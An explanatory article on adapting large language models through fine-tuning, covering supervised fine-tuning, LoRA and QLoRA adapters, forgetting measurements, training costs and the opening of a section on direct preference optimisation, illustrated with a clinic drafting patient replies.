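# Fine-tuning large language models for specialised uses: methods, prevalence and effects on alignment

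## What fine-tuning is and how it differs from prompting and retrieval

Fine-tuning means further training a machine-learning model that has already been trained, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. A company might fine-tune a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft insurance letters or sort legal documents. Fine-tuning is one form of adaptation, which means anything people do to suit a general model to a particular use. Other forms do not change the model itself. For example, a developer can write instructions for it, supply documents with each question, or build software around it.

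Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. It interests people who work on AI safety because whether a model refuses dangerous requests depends on those same numbers. People often claim that fine-tuning is the dominant way to adapt language models, and that it is the stage at which their safe behaviour is most vulnerable. Others dispute both claims, partly because people use "fine-tuning" to mean two different activities.

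Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages on its website, for a nurse to check and send. A patient writes that she has missed two doses of her blood-pressure tablets and asks whether to double the next one. A general chatbot will produce a fluent answer, but it has no access to her prescription or the clinic's rules, and it may write five paragraphs where the clinic's nurses write two sentences.

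### How training produces a chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. A large model has billions of weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they start out random. Training then adjusts them.

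Training needs a measure of error, which practitioners call the loss. For ordinary next-token training, the loss on a passage of T tokens is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum; one to which it gave a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6. The gradient of the loss records how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over and over. Fine-tuning uses the same step with different data and sometimes a different loss.

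The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is one of the few developers to publish everything it did to a model, so its Olmo 3 family is a good example to follow from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers trained the version with 32 billion weights. They began with pretraining, in which they ran the model through 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. They continued with a shorter "midtraining" on selected material, much of it mathematics and code, and then trained the model on long documents. The three steps took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips and produced a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the patient's message, a base model might well continue with a second patient's message, as on a web forum.

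Post-training, which turns a base model into one people can talk to, took about nine days, including repeated runs and testing. The team first trained the model on about 2.25 million prompts with example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, they scored the model's own answers and trained it to make the better-scored ones more likely (reinforcement learning). Post-training is not fully separate from pretraining, since the midtraining data already contained instructions and worked reasoning.

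Olmo 3 had no separate stage for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. About 86,000 of the prompts in the supervised stage, just under 4 percent, were in the safety category. The model scored 64.8 on the team's safety tests after the supervised stage, 65.3 after preference tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 83.6 after the team ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on prompts whose stated domains were mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Safety behaviour can evidently change during training that is mostly about other things, and in this case it improved.

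Safety training serves a broader aim, alignment, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines as shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. He warns that a model that matches people's preferences is not necessarily truthful or safe. His example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings of answers. It produced less toxic text than its predecessor, GPT-3, only when the prompt asked for respect. A claim that a model is aligned should therefore state which prompts it was tested on. This kind of training can take far less computation than pretraining. InstructGPT's post-training used about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

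### Who acts after the developer has finished

The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download and alter (an open-weight model) or by keeping them and selling access over the internet. Either way, most people use the model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

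A downstream developer is a person or organisation that adapts a model someone else trained. Several can adapt the same model before it is used in patient care. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial in 2024 at a large Dutch academic hospital, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies. Microsoft hosted the model, the records company Epic supplied the categories the software used to sort messages, and the hospital's clinicians decided what to do with the drafts. These steps did not require retraining GPT-4.

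Downstream developers who do train a model rarely start from a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, assumes that its readers begin with an "instruct" model, which has already learned to give answers in a usable form through supervised fine-tuning. The weights of such a model already reflect any safety training the original developer did before the downstream developer begins training.

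The word "fine-tuning" has two senses. It can mean training by a model's own developer, which nearly every chat model, including Olmo 3, has been through, so nearly every product built on a chat model relies on it. It can also mean further training downstream, which far fewer products involve. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployed AI agents through interviews and found that 14 ran on models exactly as the supplier delivered them. From this point on, "fine-tuning" on its own means the downstream kind.

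Fine-tuning is training that starts from the weights of an already trained model and adjusts those weights, or a small set of added weights, so that the change applies to later requests. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), similarly distinguishes prompting, which guides a model without modifying its parameters (another word for weights), from fine-tuning, which updates them. Neither the size of the data set nor the subject matter affects whether training counts as fine-tuning.

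### What each route would change at the clinic

The expression p(answer | context; θ) describes a model's behaviour as the probability of an answer given the model's full input (the context) and its weights (θ). Prompting and retrieval change the context, while fine-tuning changes θ. Surrounding software acts before the context reaches the model and after the answer leaves it.

In its simplest form, a prompt is a written instruction. The Dutch hospital's system had a different prompt for each of four categories (general, results, medications and paperwork), and each combined instructions with the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as allergies and current medicines. In a separate American project, *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, the prompt specified "concise (preferably under 150 characters), compassionate, and medically accurate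 responses" and included an instruction to ask the patient to come in if the situation was very urgent. Anyone at the clinic can read, debate and quickly change the prompt, but it must be sent with every request because the model keeps nothing between requests.

The clinic can also paste a few past messages and good replies into the prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this few-shot prompting and notes that the choice, order and relevance of the examples can substantially affect the result. Türkoğlu recounts the original tests of GPT-3, in which examples raised accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 64.3 to 71.2 percent without changing the weights. The GPT-3 researchers could not tell whether the examples had taught the model a task or had only helped it recognise one from pretraining.

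With retrieval, software looks up documents when a question arrives and places them in the prompt. For the patient with the missed tablets, these would be the clinic's missed-dose protocol and her medication list. Retrieval is useful where facts change. Türkoğlu describes an early test in which a model used an index of Wikipedia to answer questions about who led which country. With the 2016 index, it was right 70 percent of the time about the leaders of 2016 and 4 percent of the time about those of 2018. Replacing the index changed its answers without retraining. The methods can be combined freely, and that system had also had some fine-tuning to help it make better use of the documents.

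Tools and surrounding software cover the rest, such as a program that flags any message mentioning chest pain, a link to the appointment system, and a screen on which the nurse must approve each draft. They provide some of the most important protections in a medical product. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

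To fine-tune a model, the clinic would collect past messages with the replies its staff sent and train the model to reproduce those replies. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports a real attempt, in which researchers trained LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model, on messages and replies from primary care. Physicians gave higher ratings to ChatGPT, which had no specialised training, than to the fine-tuned model. The two systems use different base models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning, and both are now old. The results do show that the training data limits the quality of the replies to some extent, since the version fine-tuned only on the doctors' own replies scored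 well below ChatGPT, as did the doctors themselves.

A fine-tuned model can keep its replies to two sentences without an instruction in the prompt. The new weights apply to every request, including those unrelated to tablets or appointments, and nobody can tell what the model learned by reading them. The clinic can remove a bad rule from a prompt by deleting the line, but if the model learned a bad habit from the past replies, the clinic has to go back to the original weights or train again.

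| Route | What changes | What persists | Work when the base model changes | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Text sent with each request | The text, outside the model | Retest, often reword | "Two sentences; urgent cases must come in" |
| Examples in the prompt | Text sent with each request | The chosen examples | Retest choice and order | Five good replies about missed doses |
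| Retrieval | Documents placed in the prompt | The document store and its index | Retest; the documents carry over | Missed-dose protocol, medication list |
| Tools and software | Steps before and after the model's answer | The code | Retest, repair steps that relied on the old model | Chest-pain flag, nurse's approval |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or small added weights | The new weights, on every request | Train again, then retest | Thousands of past messages with replies |

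A clinic can use approaches from more than one row of the table. Sorting messages by urgency is a separate task from answering them, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* compares prompted and fine-tuned models for sorting. In the study by Pan and colleagues, four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning combined their tuned models with ordinary ones.

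### Replacing the base model

The fourth column of the table matters because suppliers retire models quickly. Under OpenAI's published schedule, GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January 2027. The company's self-service platform stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs eight days earlier, even from existing customers. A clinic with a tuned GPT-4.1 would keep its training examples but would have to use them somewhere else. Microsoft allows more time for the same model on its own service, where fine-tuned versions can run for a year after training ends. A clinic that has downloaded an open-weight model faces no such deadline, though it must still train again to move to a better model.

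Prompts are easier to move to a new model than fine-tuning is, but moving them still takes work. Teams told Pan and colleagues that prompts, tests and surrounding code all become fitted to one model's behaviour and that a newer model can break them, so some teams kept old models running. The same teams considered fine-tuned models more brittle, because each upgrade meant paying for training again.

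### Cases at the edge of the definition

Continued pretraining is further next-token training on a large body of raw text, such as a million pages of medical guidelines and notes. It uses the same loss as pretraining and no example answers. If a hospital group does this to a model it downloaded, it is fine-tuning under the definition above, because training has adjusted existing weights. When the original developer does much the same before release, it is usually called midtraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists expansion into new domains among the purposes of midtraining.

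A LoRA adapter is a small pair of trainable matrices added to a weight matrix that stays fixed. A clinic can train an adapter for a supplier's model while the supplier serves the same base model to other customers. This counts as fine-tuning because training changes the outputs the clinic gets, even though the base model stays the same. An adapter works only with the exact model for which it was made. Apple, for example, required a new adapter of about 160 megabytes for each version of its on-device model, and advised developers to try prompting and tools first. According to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, adapters are no longer supported as of the version 27 operating systems.

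Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which does not change. The clinic might have a large hosted model write 5,000 replies, then train a small model on them to run on its own computers. This counts as fine-tuning only if the small model was already trained, because a student that starts from random weights is a new model. Developers also use distillation, and the example answers in Olmo 3's supervised stage came largely from two other companies' models.

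Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. This changes the weights and can change the answers, so the clinic should retest afterwards. Plain quantisation uses no examples and no gradient step, so it is not fine-tuning. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, treat quantisation and the number of weights as matters of a model's footprint. QLoRA combines quantisation with fine-tuning by training adapters on top of a quantised model. According to Türkoğlu, it allowed researchers to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes of memory.

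Learned prompt vectors, or soft prompts, are the hardest case to classify. Instead of writing an instruction in words, the developer uses training to find a sequence of numbers that goes before the patient's message and steers the model. *Prompt Tuning for Natural Language to SQL with Embedding Fine-Tuning and RAG* (2025) groups the technique with prompting, as a less resource-intensive alternative to changing the weights, and the model's own weights do stay the same. But soft prompts just meet the definition of fine-tuning, as a very small set of added weights, because they are trainable numbers attached to a model, gradient steps set them, and nobody can read them. A program that searches for better wording falls outside the definition because it gives the clinic an English sentence.

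## Supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train a model further. The clinic would use it to train a model on its past messages and the replies its nurses sent.

### One training run, step by step

The developer first puts the examples into a file, usually with one conversation per line. Each conversation contains an instruction, the patient's message and the nurse's reply. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, a trade-press explainer (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's documentation sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with about 50 well-made ones. Suppose the clinic has 5,500 examples. It trains on 4,500, uses 500 for validation and reserves 500 for a final test.

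For each example, the training software joins the prompt x and the answer y into one sequence and runs it through the model, which computes a probability for the next token at every position. The software then ignores the positions inside the prompt, a step that practitioners call masking, and computes the loss from the answer alone:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and the sum runs over all the answer's tokens. Suppose a reply opens with "Do not double" and the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Together they add about 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, they add about 0.84. Without masking, the clinic would also be training the model to write patients' messages, including their spelling mistakes. With masking, the patient's message still affects the loss, because the probability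 of each token in the reply depends on it.

Two features of this loss limit what SFT can teach. During training, the model predicts each token from the nurse's preceding words, even where it would have written something else. In use it must continue from its own words, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training file. The loss also weights all answer tokens equally, so getting a dose wrong adds no more to it than getting a greeting wrong, if the model gave the nurse's token the same probability in both cases. A nurse therefore still needs to read the drafts, even when the loss is low.

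The software averages the loss over a small batch of examples, perhaps 16, and takes one gradient step. One full pass through the clinic's 4,500 examples, called an epoch, then takes about 280 steps. Rijo gives one to four epochs as the common range, with a learning rate well below that of pretraining to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), which tests ways to limit the side effects of SFT on models with about 3 billion weights, uses a learning rate of 0.00001 for its ordinary SFT runs.

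After each epoch, the clinic computes the loss on the 500 validation examples. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model is memorising replies (overfitting), and the clinic should go back to weights it saved earlier. Because the clinic chooses the settings with the best validation score, that score is partly luck, and the clinic needs the untouched test set to get an unbiased estimate. All messages from one patient should go into the same set (training, validation or test). Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of messages the model has already seen.

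### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining on raw text, such as a hospital group's guidelines and notes, involves no prompts to mask, so every token counts towards the loss. It exposes the model to a field's vocabulary and facts but does not train it to respond to prompts.

Continued pretraining can even weaken that skill. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined models that their developer had specialised in this way, including Qwen2.5-Coder for programming. A coder model asked who the president of the United States is may answer and then continue into computer code. For this reason, developers usually follow continued pretraining with SFT.

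They also mix general text in with the domain text. If every batch consists of medical notes, nothing in the loss registers damage to the model's Spanish or its arithmetic, and gradient steps are free to cause it. Mixing changes the quantity that training lowers to

L = (1 − λ) L_domain + λ L_general

where λ is the share of general text. A step that improves the medical predictions at the expense of everything else now raises the second term. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) lists this kind of mixing among the established remedies for losing general knowledge. Another remedy on its list is to have the original model help produce the task data, so that the new text stays close to what the model would have written anyway. That helps a downstream developer, who rarely has the data on which the original developer trained.

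### Forgetting and how to measure it

Forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour during later training, can be severe. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. Eight specialised in mathematics and eight in coding, and most of these 16 are popular downloads. The researchers trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutritional content from a description. All three groups improved greatly at their own task, but scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average.

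| Speciality | Trained skill, before and after | Another ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems solved: 11.3%, 56.0% | Following formatting instructions: 71.3%, 52.7% |
| Coding | Programming problems solved: 20.1%, 55.5% | Answering questions in a conversation: 95.9%, 62.2% |
| Nutrition | Average error (lower is better): 35.3, 16.4 | Recognising that a message is not about food: 98.8%, 22.6% |

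A nutrition model replied to the message "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The nutrition models were trained on English descriptions. When given a description in another language, they answered in that language 77.3 percent of the time before training and 1.9 percent after.

Harmon and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with a measure that tracks each question separately. Average scores can hide forgetting because gains on some questions offset losses on others, even though learning one fact does not make up for losing another. Their measure of forgetting, F, is the share of questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They count changes from wrong to right separately, as "backward transfer".

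Their tests are multiple choice, so they also correct for luck. If a model guesses among k options whenever it does not know the answer, each lucky guess comes with k − 1 unlucky ones. With accuracy a, the share of lucky answers is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). Some of these will turn into wrong answers on the second test even though the model has lost nothing, and the expected share is

F_chance = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

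In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model gets 800 right before training and 700 after it. Training changes 150 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, but F, which counts only the lost answers, is 15 percent. Lucky guesses account for 2 percentage points of F (0.2/3 × 0.3), which leaves 13 points of forgetting beyond chance.

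Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training. They found low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining and after instruction tuning (SFT on a broad range of requests). Larger models tended to forget less. Earlier academic studies often reported much more forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues suggest that those studies used training set-ups unlike the ones developers use.

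The two sets of results may differ partly because the teams tested different things. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested whether the model could still answer knowledge and reasoning questions correctly, and they showed base models a few examples of the required format. Tang and colleagues also tested whether a model followed a formatting rule, kept to the user's language and recognised an irrelevant message. A model can keep its knowledge but become worse at responding to what the user asked. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may partly capture knowledge that is still there but has become harder to draw out. The amount of training probably matters too. Harmon and colleagues found mixed effects, which no single factor explained, when they studied heavy further training of models that already followed instructions. Many of the models Tang and colleagues downloaded had been trained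 this way.

The clinic should therefore test its tuned model on requests that are not in its training file, such as a message in Turkish or a question about parking. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* applies the same principle by using general tests alongside the test for the target task.

To work around forgetting without further training, Tang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model as context and asked for a final reply. The combination solved 53.8 percent of the competition problems, close to the fine-tuned model's 56.0 percent, and averaged within 2.2 points of the original model on general abilities. It requires a second model call for every request. In a small comparison in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT but learned the new task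 more slowly.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Ordinary SFT, or full fine-tuning, adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, trains far fewer parameters.

Most of a language model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. Full fine-tuning turns a matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW records the change to every entry and is as large as W. LoRA is based on the idea that a much simpler ΔW is enough.

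The simplest kind of matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The column (1, 0, 2) and the row (3, 1, 0) produce a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0), so six numbers determine nine. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank 1. Adding r of them together gives a matrix of rank r at most. If B holds the r columns and A holds the r rows, their sum is the product BA, and LoRA replaces W with

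W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Training adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. If W is 4096 × 4096, a typical size in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.78 percent of the number in W. At rank 256, the share is 12.5 percent.

The developer chooses the constant α, often 32. Dividing α by the rank r keeps the first updates about the same size as r changes, so a learning rate that suits rank 16 will roughly suit rank 64.

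Before training begins, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, then the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Each gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so if both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With a random A, the first step changes B, and after that both can change.

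After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. If the developer keeps the adapter separate instead, removing it restores the original model exactly.

The usual explanation for why low-rank adapters need so few trained parameters is that adapting a trained model requires adjusting it in relatively few directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, cites research on "intrinsic dimension" and suggests that a model with 175 billion weights may need fewer than 10,000 adjustable directions for a given task. It concludes that fine-tuning doesn't change a model's knowledge, only how the model combines it.

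That conclusion goes too far, because full fine-tuning does not produce a low-rank change. Biderman and colleagues measured the changes it makes in 2024. According to the review of earlier work in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), they found that capturing 90 percent of the variance in those changes would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Where LoRA works, it does so because a good enough low-rank change also exists.

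### Memory, QLoRA and many adapters on one model

LoRA became popular largely because it saves memory. For every weight it trains, the software must also store a gradient. Adam, the most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), adds two running averages of past gradients. In a common arrangement, the weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4, and the two averages 8, for a total of 16 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights then needs about 112 gigabytes before counting activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps for each example. Nvidia's H100, a common chip, holds 80 gigabytes, though the largest single chips now available to rent hold more than 112.

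With LoRA, the 7 billion frozen weights need 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices adds roughly 40 million trainable weights, which take up about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, bringing the total to just under 15 gigabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives similar proportions for a model ten times as large, with 145 gigabytes for LoRA and at least 560 for full fine-tuning. The 560 figure works out to only 8 bytes per weight; at the 16 bytes used above, full fine-tuning of the same model would need 1,120 gigabytes.

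QLoRA saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the 7 billion weights fit into 3.5 gigabytes. The software expands each matrix to higher precision only while calculating with it, and trains the adapter at ordinary precision. For a model with 65 billion weights, 48 gigabytes were enough because the frozen weights took up only about 33. Full fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per weight, would have needed more than 1,000 gigabytes.

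LoRA saves less computation than memory. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step and adds about 6Nr multiplications for an adapter of rank r. With N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67 percent of the multiplications that full fine-tuning does.

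Separate adapters also let one server run many tuned versions of a model, with little extra memory for each. For an input x, the adapted matrix produces Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). The server can compute Wx for all its customers together and then add each customer's own small term. At 2 bytes per weight, an adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes. A hundred clinics could therefore share one 14-gigabyte base model and 8 gigabytes of adapters, whereas a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up 1,400 gigabytes.

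### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Researchers have argued since 2021 about what LoRA gives up in return. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* traces the early history. The original LoRA paper reported that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. In a 2023 comparison over more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a much smaller model, LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. In the most influential challenge, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. The adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

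*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, investigates the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tried a range of learning rates for each condition and kept the best. They compared methods mainly by loss. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss. The researchers report that LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1.

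How well adapters work for SFT depends on where they are placed and how much the model has to learn. Many developers followed the original paper in putting adapters only on the attention matrices, which control how each token uses information from earlier ones. Thinking Machines found that this learns more slowly than adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. The number of trainable weights cannot explain the difference, because an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million.

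The amount to learn matters because an adapter can hold only so much information, and the article offers a rough way to estimate the limit. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and that ordinary text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. An adapter with 40 million weights could then hold about 80 million bits. The clinic's 4,500 replies, at 60 tokens each, contain only about 270,000 bits, but a million pages of medical text might run to 500 million tokens, about six times what the adapter could hold. The estimate is crude, because a model can learn something useful from a text without memorising it, but it is consistent with the experimental results. Biderman and colleagues found the most persistent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, and Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls short there. An adapter that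 runs out of room keeps learning, but more slowly than full fine-tuning would. In some experiments, LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when the batches were large, and a higher rank did not help.

A fair comparison of the two methods requires a separate learning rate for each. In these experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of why. A developer who reuses the settings from a full fine-tuning run will train the adapter at far too low a rate and may conclude that LoRA does not work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on Qwen3-4B, found the same tenfold ratio, and LoRA again matched full fine-tuning when there was little data.

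Careless tuning has distorted much of the research on LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 had kept the learning rate fixed. They then compared nine of the improved versions with plain LoRA on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, tuning the learning rate properly for each. The best results were within 1 to 2 percent of one another, although some of the original papers had reported gains of 10 percent or far more. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which only one method had its learning rate tuned, but it does not show that plain LoRA equals full fine-tuning, which the study did not test.

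The older claims of parity are also flawed, according to 2022 work cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, because early reports used the same data to select the best version of a model and to report its score. The disagreement continues, at least in how researchers describe the field. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) states that LoRA "often underperforms full fine-tuning". The better-controlled evidence supports Thinking Machines' claim of parity for a few thousand examples of a narrow task, provided that the adapters cover all the layers and the developer tunes the learning rate. Full fine-tuning keeps its advantage for teaching a model a large new body of knowledge.

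It is less clear whether LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning when it learns just as much. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA shifted a model's word choices less than full fine-tuning did during instruction tuning, but full fine-tuning fitted the training data more closely. LoRA may therefore forget less partly because it learns less. The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* measured learning but not forgetting, so a developer who picks LoRA to protect a model's other abilities should still test them.

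### What training costs

Most companies that sell fine-tuning charge by the token. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, charges for the tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of epochs, plus the tokens it processes in validation. If each of the clinic's examples has 400 tokens, including the instruction and the patient's message, training on 4,500 examples for three epochs uses 5.4 million tokens. Three validation rounds of 500 examples add 0.6 million, for a total of 6 million.

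Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices for LoRA training on the company's Tinker service, and Fireworks AI sells training for a similar range of open-weight models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* still lists prices for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, but OpenAI has closed the service to new users. The last column shows what training on the clinic's 6 million tokens would cost at each price.

| Model | Price list and date | Per million tokens | Clinic's run |
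|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines, 13 November 2026 | $0.44 | $2.64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking Machines, 13 November 2026 | $4.10 | $24.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI, 21 November 2026 (existing users only) | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | Fireworks AI, early December 2026 | $14.58 | $87.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI, 21 November 2026 (existing users only) | $25.00 | $150.00 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Thinking Machines, 13 November 2026 | $32.00 | $192.00 |

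Thinking Machines sets its price by the number of weights a model uses for each token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights at a time, so they can cost less to train than smaller models. On the company's list, a model with 35 billion weights that uses 3 billion for each token costs $1.18 per million tokens, less than a third of the price of Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion. Training on longer documents costs more. The price for Qwen3.8-27B rises from $4.10 to $7.46 when the maximum length goes from 64,000 tokens to 256,000.

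LoRA does not always reduce the price of fine-tuning as much as it reduces computation. An older price list in Together AI's *Model Shaping* lists LoRA at $0.48 per million tokens and full fine-tuning at $0.54 for models with up to 16 billion weights. LoRA was 11 percent cheaper but used about a third less computation.

At these prices, a single run is a minor expense. Together AI has a minimum charge of $4 for most jobs, which is more than the clinic's run on Qwen3-8B would cost at the Thinking Machines rate. In 2026 the company published instructions for training a small text classifier, titled *How to train your own Jev for $17*. A developer will usually need several runs to find good settings, but even then most of the costs in the table would only rise to tens or hundreds of dollars.

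Running the tuned model can cost much more than training it. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for an H100 chip, so a clinic that reserved one around the clock would pay $5,760 in a 30-day month. It could avoid most of that by letting the chip shut down when idle, or by renting space for an adapter on a base model shared with other customers. Staff time is harder to avoid. If a nurse spent one minute checking each of the 5,500 past replies before they went into the files, the work would take about 92 hours.

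## Preference tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

SFT trains a model to imitate good example answers, which somebody has to write first. The clinic's nurses may not have time to write 5,000 excellent replies, but they can quickly say which of two drafts is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and that some of what people write is not worth imitating. For example, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes without making them as often as programmers do. Some answers are also hard to produce but easy to check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests.

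### Direct preference optimisation

In the older method of learning from comparisons, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones people compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single loss.

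Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w (the winner) and a rejected answer y_l (the loser). The loss is

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log( p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here p_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and p_ref is the probability given by the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before DPO began. Each fraction therefore shows how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

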